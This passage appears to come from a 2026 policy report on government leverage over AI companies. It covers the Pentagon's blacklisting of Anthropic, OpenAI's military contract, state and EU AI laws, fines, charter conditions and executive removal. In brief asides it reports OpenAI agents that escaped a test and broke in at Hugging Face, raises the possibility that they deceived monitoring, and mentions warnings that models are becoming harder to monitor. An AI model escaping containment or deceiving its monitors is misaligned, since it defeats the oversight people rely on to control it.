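OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the same day. Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI had tried to stop their companies from undercutting Anthropic. In a joint open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, they asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses and argued that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that another would give in. The signers made a specific request in time for their leaders to act on it, but did not threaten to do anything if it was ignored. The Pentagon also needed only one other good supplier to agree.

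According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI nevertheless claims that the models may not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. It says it can enforce these limits because its models run only in the cloud, it keeps full control of its safety filters, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the military.

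The contract's wording is weaker than that list suggests. It forbids the Pentagon to let the system independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause does not apply where no rule requires human control. OpenAI says that later changes in the law would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. But the clauses it published give a specific date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The restriction to the cloud may therefore limit the Pentagon more than the contract's wording does, since OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself.

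The original clause on surveillance was also tied to existing law and did not mention purchased data. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's description of it "misleading at best". OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March, after protests from staff and the public, including the QuitGPT boycott. Under it, the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the ban covers personal data the government buys. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

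This amendment addressed the gap Amodei had described four days earlier, although the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reports that Sam Altman told employees about it in an internal memo, which he then published. He seems to have thought the employees needed convincing.

On paper, OpenAI obtained much of what the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic. Tech Policy Press called this "perplexing". One plausible explanation is that OpenAI wrote its limits as descriptions of what the law already required, so the Pentagon did not have to concede that a company could forbid something lawful. Hegseth may have cared more about that principle than about either of the disputed uses. Personal hostility towards Amodei may also have mattered.

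The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that outsiders cannot check how well OpenAI's limits work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the news site had to sue to obtain records of the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### What the designation forbids

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government keep a company's products out of government systems because someone might use them for spying or sabotage. Officials normally apply it to firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic said no American company had received the designation before.

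Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and told other contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor.

Hegseth had publicly announced a much broader order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that the law did not allow this. By his reading, a company that made aircraft parts for the Pentagon could not use Claude as a direct part of that contract, but could still use it in work for other customers.

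The Justice Department later accepted most of this. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told a court that contractors could use Claude for other work. They said one of Hegseth's two designations would not even stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military system, although the Pentagon could forbid this in other ways.

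The difference between a narrow and a complete ban could be worth more than the contract itself. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic sold $3 billion a year to companies that also held Pentagon contracts, and that 5% of those sales went directly into Pentagon work. A ban covering only that work would cost Anthropic $150 million a year, while a complete ban would cost it all $3 billion. If the ban was legally narrow but customers making up a fifth of these sales left to avoid trouble with the Pentagon, their departure alone would cost it $600 million a year. A government can therefore do a lot of damage with a threat, even if judges later narrow or reject it.

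Anthropic told the courts that it stood to lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. It had an incentive to give a high figure, and its rapid growth during 2026 makes the damage hard to see from outside. But even the low end of its range exceeds the value of the $200 million contract.

### Two lawsuits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and Congress allows only one court to review designations under the newer law.

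| | Section 3252, the older procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| First ruling | Lin blocked the designation provisionally on 26 March | The judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | Lin struck it down on 27 August | The judges upheld it by 2 to 1 on 25 September |
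| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views and violated its constitutional rights. She concluded that invoking national security does not give officials "a blank check to punish and retaliate" against their critics (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Lin noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which officials would have been unlikely to do if they truly feared sabotage. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

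In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition depends on what the company does and "not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. Katsas replied that it still shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. In his view, Hegseth also did not have to examine every possible use of Claude to find a milder remedy.

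Katsas found no retaliation. He agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the law than on the facts. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Lin was also ruling on the broad bans, which were much harder to justify as protection against faulty software than the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its own systems. But the judges gave incompatible accounts of the officials' main motive.

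Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" in the 2018 law refers to deliberate subversion, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

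Her warning applies directly to OpenAI, which says it keeps full control of its safety filters and can update them. Every frontier developer also changes its models' behaviour by training new versions. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably make a similar case against any developer that refused a use it wanted.

### From summer to December

The White House and the Pentagon treated Anthropic differently. At the end of June, Anthropic settled a separate dispute with the administration over access to its Fable model. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." The next day, Michael wrote that the company was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

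California's state government formed a partnership with Anthropic in June, according to *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026). Governments within one country can therefore put conflicting pressures on a supplier, and smaller buyers do not automatically follow the largest one.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

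The D.C. Circuit had not announced by 20 November whether it would rehear the case. In October, 17 former national security officials from both parties urged it to. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion will remain in force unless the court overturns it.

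### Why neither side gave way

In February, the Pentagon depended heavily on Anthropic. Michael later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". OpenAI's agreement gave Hegseth another choice. If every other frontier developer had refused the same uses as Anthropic, he would have had to accept Anthropic's limits, do without a frontier model on classified networks or try emergency powers.

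Amodei promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, until the Pentagon had replaced it. He thereby gave up his main source of leverage, which was to make the change more painful by withdrawing Claude at once. He probably had little choice, because the Pentagon's complaint was that Anthropic might switch off its software during an operation, and cutting off the military in the middle of a war would have proved the complaint right.

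Replacing Claude took about half a year. Michael, who had every reason to describe the change as a success, said that some users of Maven, a military intelligence system run by Palantir, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems, but blamed the difference mainly on features those systems lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals also began calling small defence start-ups. Buyers who have installed several models will find it easier to drop the next supplier that refuses a request.

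Anthropic could replace the Pentagon's money more easily than the Pentagon could replace Claude. Its other sales were growing quickly, partly because some customers seem to have approved of the refusal. It had also given up revenue of this size before. Amodei said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost the company several hundred million dollars.

Conceding would also have had drawbacks for Anthropic. Curi reports that researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash. Curi does not name them or describe what they did, so it is hard to tell whether they prevented an agreement or only narrowed what Amodei could offer. But rivals would gladly have hired any who left over a broken promise, and the researchers' objections could have made conceding more harmful to Anthropic than losing the contract. Pressure from staff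 can also help a leader in negotiations, because he can truthfully say that his employees will not accept further concessions.

The Pentagon's threat was credible, since Hegseth carried it out. By the concession test, Amodei refused either because he expected to lose less by resisting than by conceding, or because he would not give up these two limits whatever the consequences. He wrote that the company could not accept the demand "in good conscience". Baron and Diermeier would call him a recalcitrant target, and they expect campaigners to avoid such targets. Hegseth may still have had a reason to target him if he wanted to show other suppliers what would happen if they refused.

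Hegseth had no power to dismiss Amodei. To remove him by pressuring the company, Hegseth would have had to persuade Anthropic's directors that keeping their chief executive would do the company too much harm. They had little reason to think so while revenue was growing, customers were praising the company and it was preparing to list its shares. A smaller developer that sold mostly to the military might have replaced its leader within weeks.

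Pressure from the administration may still have led Anthropic to give some of Amodei's work to someone else, even though he remained in charge. According to Curi, personality differences had made the clash worse, and Anthropic increasingly relied on Tom Brown, another co-founder, to deal with the White House.

The courts limited how far the punishment of Anthropic spread and published evidence that both sides would rather have kept private, but they did not make either side concede. They also could not make the Pentagon buy from Anthropic again, and Judge Lin wrote that it was free to choose its own AI supplier.

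### Who should decide what the military may do?

Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that elected governments, not company executives such as Amodei, should decide how the military uses lawful technology. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI cannot reserve control over lawful military uses. This argument has more force for AI than for most weapons. A company cannot change how a tank drives after selling it, but an AI developer can make the next version of its model refuse orders that the last one obeyed, and commanders need to know before an operation what their software will do.

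Amodei accepted part of this. He wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never tried to veto a particular operation. He wanted two general limits that the Pentagon knew about when it bought the product. Commanders can plan around a limit written in the contract much more easily than around an executive who objects to individual missions, which is why the two sides' different accounts of the Maduro operation matter so much.

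The appeal to democracy is also weaker when the public cannot see what officials are doing. Congress has not considered most of the surveillance that AI now makes possible, so "any lawful use" leaves officials to interpret old laws, often in secret. That is a good reason for Congress to write new laws, but a weaker one for letting a chief executive set the limits, since another chief executive might set very different ones.

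But a supplier does not need democratic authority to refuse a sale. A builder who refuses to build a prison leaves the government free to hire another. Anthropic had an especially good case on weapons, because it knew more than its customer about how its product fails and could be blamed for any resulting deaths if it sold something it thought unsafe. Refusals are harder to defend when only one company can supply something the country needs. The Pentagon's switch to other models suggests that Anthropic was not in that position for long.

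The remaining dispute is about punishment. If the Pentagon had ended the contract, Anthropic would have lost $200 million but kept its other customers. Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. The designation and the threats to contractors could leave Anthropic worse off than if it had never sold to the military. A buyer that does this to a seller who has refused its terms is using coercion. The 17 former officials warned that the ruling would let any administration punish "any company that falls out of favor".

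The Pentagon's best reply is that it cannot protect its own systems if contractors build Claude into the parts they supply. That justifies keeping Claude out of those parts, but not ordering an aircraft manufacturer to stop using Claude for its civilian work. The government's lawyers did not try to defend such an order in court. OpenAI, which gained most from Anthropic's exclusion, told the government that it opposed the designation.

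### Looser limits at other companies

Hegseth failed to change Anthropic's terms but largely succeeded in changing the terms on which the Pentagon buys AI. In January 2026, the terms for the main frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks prohibited two kinds of use even when they were lawful. By September, most of the AI work on those networks ran on other companies' models. OpenAI's contract allowed all lawful purposes, with limits that mostly follow existing law, and Google had agreed to similar terms in April despite its employees' letter. Google had dropped its pledge on weapons before the dispute began, so the Pentagon was not solely responsible for that shift. But after March, every developer knew what might happen to a company that refused the Pentagon's terms.

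Governments can use the same powers to make AI companies more careful. OpenAI's contract cites a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, a condition that few private buyers would think to impose. Officials could also refuse to buy from any developer that will not admit outside inspectors or report its accidents. A developer that wanted the contract would have to accept these terms, which would benefit its other customers too.

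Anyone who wants governments to use their purchasing power against reckless leaders has to consider how future officials might use it. A law that let the government exclude only companies that failed a published safety test would be harder to use against a cautious supplier than one that let a single official decide which companies are a risk.

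## Laws, lawsuits and regulators' power over company leaders

A government can use its purchases to influence only the AI developers that want its business, but its laws also bind those that sell it nothing. Because the laws bind competitors too, a leader who complies has less reason to fear that a rival will gain by refusing. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, the former Delaware chief justice Leo Strine (2025) compares companies without firm rules to footballers with a weak referee, where by the second half "even the cleanest players engage in dodgy tackles".

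Most AI laws apply to the company rather than the person who runs it. Officials can demand safety plans, fine the company, attach conditions to its charter and order it to change a product. A few older laws let officials punish executives personally or bar them from office, but the main AI laws do not.

### What AI laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of their text. All three cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold doesn't measure a model's ability, so a developer that trains a very capable model efficiently enough can fall below it.

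A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send officials a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework".

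The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe and also requires developers of the most advanced ones to assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. It presumes that a model is in this advanced group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The table's American entries come mainly from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

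| Law | When it applies | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days | First US law to make developers follow their own published frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | A dedicated office inside the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with frameworks from 2028 | 72 hours | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
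| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Without undue delay | Officials can test a model and have it withdrawn |

A serious accident can still fall outside the state reporting rules. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm generally counts only if it comes from a risk that meets the act's definition of catastrophic. OpenAI may therefore not have had to tell California about its escaped agents' break-in at Hugging Face, unless the agents had deceived the company to get past its monitoring. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers had narrowed the definitions of some kinds of incident to cover only those that actually cause harm.

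European officials also learned of the break-in late. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

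By October, the EU was investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, though *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises doubts about whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission then asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, which three dismissed OpenAI researchers had warned about in their open letter.

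### How much do the fines deter?

OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year by November 2026, or roughly $95,000 a minute. The table compares that figure with the highest fines available. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the European maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
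|---|---|---|---|
| California, per violation, and New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

The state fines alone are too small to deter a profitable decision. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company's framework calls for another month of tests, which would cost it $500 million in profit. If its leader ignored the framework and the company paid the maximum fine for a first violation, it would still be $499 million better off. Under the European maximum, obeying would be more profitable on average if the chance of a full fine was more than one in three. A fast-growing company would face a somewhat smaller European fine than the table suggests, because the EU uses the previous year's turnover.

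Lawmakers in both California and New York had considered larger fines. The California committee's analysis shows that the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment reduced the maximum for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI would earn the original $30 million in a little over five hours.

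New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement gives officials less leverage than a licence they could threaten to take away. The statement mostly contains addresses, major owners and contact details, and the specific penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which OpenAI would earn in about four minutes.

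Fines for several violations could add up to a larger sum, and a company that broke its own framework would also face bad publicity. But the company pays the fine, not its leader. The company also writes the framework, so penalties for breaking it give cautious lawyers a reason to promise less in it. However, developers must publish and justify any important change to the framework within 30 days, which gives employees and reporters something specific to criticise. The disclosure duties will therefore probably constrain leaders more than the fines will, because they give evidence to people with more leverage.

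### The conditions on OpenAI's charter

Two attorneys general obtained more from OpenAI than these fines could have, because the company needed their consent. In 2024, OpenAI planned to free its business from its nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. Either could have sued to stop the plan. A delay past the end of 2025 would have allowed SoftBank to cut its planned investment by billions of dollars.

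OpenAI dropped the original plan in May 2025 and kept the nonprofit in control. In October, the attorneys general agreed not to object to the new structure, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Besides confirming the foundation's power over the company's directors and the safety committee's power to halt releases, they obtained these terms:

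- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The chair of the safety committee may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least one other foundation director must also have no seat on the company's board.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors or a move out of the state.
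- Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and the officials can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review changes that require notice.

The first term may matter most. Directors of a public benefit corporation can normally defend almost any decision as a reasonable compromise between its mission and profit, but OpenAI's directors cannot use that defence for a safety decision. A judge would still have to decide whether a dispute was about safety, and directors could argue that releasing a model soon would serve the mission.

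Neither attorney general received a veto over future changes or the power to dismiss a director or an executive. If Bonta thought OpenAI had broken the California agreement, he would have to take the dispute to a San Francisco court. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

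Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the conditions, though the conditions may still have had some effect. By September 2026, the foundation had two directors who had no vote on the company's board, as the conditions required. But the attorneys general had the most leverage before the restructuring, while OpenAI was waiting for their decision, and they used most of it when they consented.

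An attorney general can sometimes remove a nonprofit's leader for misconduct. In 2020, New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association and its head, Wayne LaPierre, accusing him of spending the organization's money on himself. LaPierre resigned just before the trial in January 2024, and a judge later barred him from paid positions there for ten years. It is much easier to prove that a leader spent a nonprofit's money on private flights and holidays than that he took excessive risks, so a similar lawsuit would be more useful against a dishonest leader of an AI nonprofit than against a reckless one.

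### Grok and orders to change a product

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women and children to undress or sexualise them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Several governments responded within weeks.

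| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful images and report what it had done |
| 9 January | X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation, and X said Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes |
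| 26 January | The European Commission opened an investigation under its law on online platforms |
| 3 February | French authorities searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk to a voluntary interview in April |

X's first change satisfied few critics, because it left the tool available to anyone who paid. The second was much stricter and applied to subscribers too. Malaysia restored access in late January, and Indonesia followed on 1 February after X gave it assurances. But Reuters journalists who tested Grok after the second change found that it still often produced sexualised images, even when they said the person in the photograph had not consented.

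Because so many governments acted at once, nobody outside X can tell which of them persuaded it to change. X probably earned little in Indonesia and Malaysia, but their blocks showed how quickly a government could cut off the product. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, although an investigation takes months. Conceding was also easy for X, because the governments objected to one feature that few advertisers wanted to appear beside, and X could restrict it without weakening Grok's other abilities.

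The EU has since changed its law to cover such products directly. 高 reports that, from 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act bans systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

European officials can also act against a model that poses a much larger danger. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can first request documents, then examine the model itself. Finally, under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face the 3% fine. Uuk reports that three campaign groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to use all these powers if necessary.

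An order to withdraw a leading model would be much harder to issue than a demand about Grok's images, because European companies that had built products on the model would lose access to it and might press officials to back down. The order would cover only Europe, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere. But it would cost the company far more than most fines, which could give the directors a reason to consider replacing their chief executive.

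### State lawsuits and a voluntary accord

States can also use consumer protection laws that long predate chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

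These cases could cost OpenAI much more than the new AI safety laws. Many consumer laws set a penalty for each violation, and a court may count each affected user as a separate violation. At a hypothetical $5,000 per violation, 200,000 violations would cost $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one breach of SB 53. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over facial recognition.

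The states could also ask for court orders that change how ChatGPT treats children or require an outside monitor. But cases about deception depend on what OpenAI told its users. A company that disclosed its product's dangers would have a better defence than one that called the same product safe, so the suits check misleading claims more than risky decisions.

The White House instead relied on a voluntary accord that it reached with frontier developers in September 2026. Officials have no legal means of punishing a company that breaks it. Seven companies had made an earlier set of voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and others joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average score was only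 slightly above half, which is a reason for caution about the new accord. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders had no way to check.

A voluntary promise can still restrict a leader a little. If a company knowingly breaks a public promise, regulators can treat it as deception. The White House also has other ways to put pressure on a company, as it did with Anthropic when the company refused the Pentagon's terms. A leader may therefore keep a promise that no court would enforce, though perhaps more from fear of officials than from concern for safety.

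### Personal liability

A few laws punish executives for what happens at their companies. In 1975, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rat-contaminated food in one of its warehouses. Under food safety law, prosecutors had to show that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to do so, but not that he intended any harm. He was fined only $250, but other executives learned that delegating a job might not protect them from a criminal record.

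Regulators can also impose duties that follow an executive to another company. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a breach exposed about 2.5 million customers' data. If Rellas leads another business that collects data from many people, he must set up a security programme there too. In Britain, senior managers can commit a crime by failing to stop their company from withholding information from Ofcom or misleading it about online safety.

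The state AI laws and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models impose fines on developers rather than on their leaders. Strine wants companies, at least at first, to pay for harm their AI causes without victims having to prove fault. He says a company's ignorance of how its AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense." If a company put its AI in a subsidiary with little money, he would make the parent pay, and the individual investors if the parent could not.

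This proposal would stop a developer from using a subsidiary with no assets to avoid liability. It would seldom reach a leader's own money at a company as rich as Alphabet, which could pay for most accidents. A leader might have to pay after a disaster that bankrupted the company, but could cover only a tiny part of the damage. A leader who expects to be bankrupted by any large disaster also has no extra financial reason to avoid the very worst ones. Strict rules before a release therefore matter more for catastrophic risks than for ordinary accidents.

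### Barring executives from office

US banking regulators can remove a bank's chief executive and ban that person from the industry. They have to prove misconduct, such as breaking a law or running the bank unsafely, and show that it probably harmed the bank or its depositors, or benefited the executive. They must also show that the executive was dishonest or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety. The executive can demand a hearing and then appeal to a court. In urgent cases, regulators can suspend the executive before the hearing.

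Regulators often ban executives only after they have left. John Stumpf retired as head of Wells Fargo in 2016, after the public learned that its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Regulators did not ban him from banking until January 2020. Britain tries to prevent problems by requiring regulators to approve a bank's chief executive before they take the job.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a court to bar someone from leading any company that must publish regular accounts. It must prove that the person committed securities fraud and is unfit to serve. The SEC sought such a bar against Musk in September 2018, after he claimed on Twitter to have "funding secured" to buy out Tesla's other shareholders. Tesla's shares fell by 14% the day after the SEC sued, and the two sides settled a day later. Musk gave up the chairmanship for at least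 three years, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million, but he remained chief executive.

The SEC's chair said at the time that particular people's skills can be important to a company's success. The SEC exists to protect investors, and Tesla's investors would have lost money if the agency had removed Musk. A frontier developer's dependence on its head could protect that person in the same way.

A similar case could threaten Dario Amodei or Mark Zuckerberg if either misled investors about a model's dangers. It could not succeed against a leader who described the dangers honestly and released the model anyway. A bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company would threaten Sam Altman less while OpenAI remains private, but it would be a serious obstacle if OpenAI listed its shares.

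A court order would also bind founders who control the vote, since super-voting shares would not let Musk or Zuckerberg overrule a judge. But a founder barred from office could keep the shares and use them to elect directors who would choose a loyal successor. US banking law addresses this by also forbidding a banned person to vote for a bank's directors without the regulators' approval. The SEC's bar has no equivalent rule. A power to remove the founder of an AI company would achieve much less unless it also covered the founder's votes.

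### Leaders whom governments confronted informally

Governments have sometimes forced out or weakened a company's leader without using a formal power to remove them. In three well-known cases, the result depended largely on what the company needed from officials.

By March 2009, the carmaker General Motors (GM) had received $13.4 billion in emergency federal loans and wanted up to $16.6 billion more. Steven Rattner, who led President Obama's task force on the car industry, asked GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign. Wagoner agreed, and the company announced his departure within days. Obama had no legal power to dismiss him, but GM would probably have collapsed without the loans, so neither Wagoner nor GM's board could credibly refuse.

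No frontier developer depends on the US government to that extent. That could change if investors stopped paying for data centres and a developer asked the government for a bailout. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that federal guarantees might make it cheaper to borrow money to buy chips, then quickly said the company was not seeking them. A government that guaranteed such loans could insist on a say in who ran the company.

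On 7 August 2025, President Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign immediately. A senator had questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies and a criminal case involving a firm he used to run. Tan kept his job. He met Trump on 11 August, and Trump then praised him. On 22 August, Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10% in return for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already been due to receive as grants.

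Intel needed the money, but the government also needed Intel, the only American company that made advanced processors on a large scale in the United States. Trump could accept shares instead of a resignation because no law obliged him to prove his accusation or stick to his demand. The stake did not resolve the concerns about China that he had given as his reason for the demand. A president could make a similar bargain with an AI company, leaving its leader in office in return for shares or political favours.

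The Chinese authorities went further against Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba. Ma controlled more than half of the votes in Ant Group, a payments and lending company related to Alibaba, though he was not its chief executive. On 24 October 2020, he criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. They summoned him on 2 November. The next day, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's $37 billion share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. Ma then disappeared from public view for almost three months.

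In January 2023, Ant announced changes that reduced Ma's share of the votes to about 6%. Officials had ended a founder's control, which none of the American powers described here has done at a frontier developer. They had some good reasons to regulate Ant, which arranged enormous numbers of loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books. But the timing suggested that they were also punishing Ma for his speech, and he had no independent court to decide between those explanations.

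### Should regulators be able to dismiss an AI leader?

A regulator's power to remove leaders is most clearly useful at companies like Meta and SpaceX, where other shareholders cannot dismiss the leader. The regulator could also remove a leader whom employees and customers wanted to keep. If OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman under a regulator's binding order in 2023, the staff could still have threatened to leave, but the directors could not have reinstated him to keep them.

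Regulators would need enough expertise to tell a reckless decision from a reasonable one. The EU has begun to build this expertise. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent scientists who support the AI Office and national authorities. But officials have to compete for a small group of people with developers who can offer them millions of dollars. Officials also rely on companies for information, and the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders pointed out that the most demanding rules depend on what developers report about themselves.

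Officials must also be willing to use their powers against companies that bring jobs and tax revenue. California's agreement with OpenAI, for example, contains safety terms, but it also commits the company to keeping its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties, and credits it with more than $1 billion a year in benefits to California's economy. An attorney general who later sued OpenAI would risk some of the economic benefits the agreement was meant to protect.

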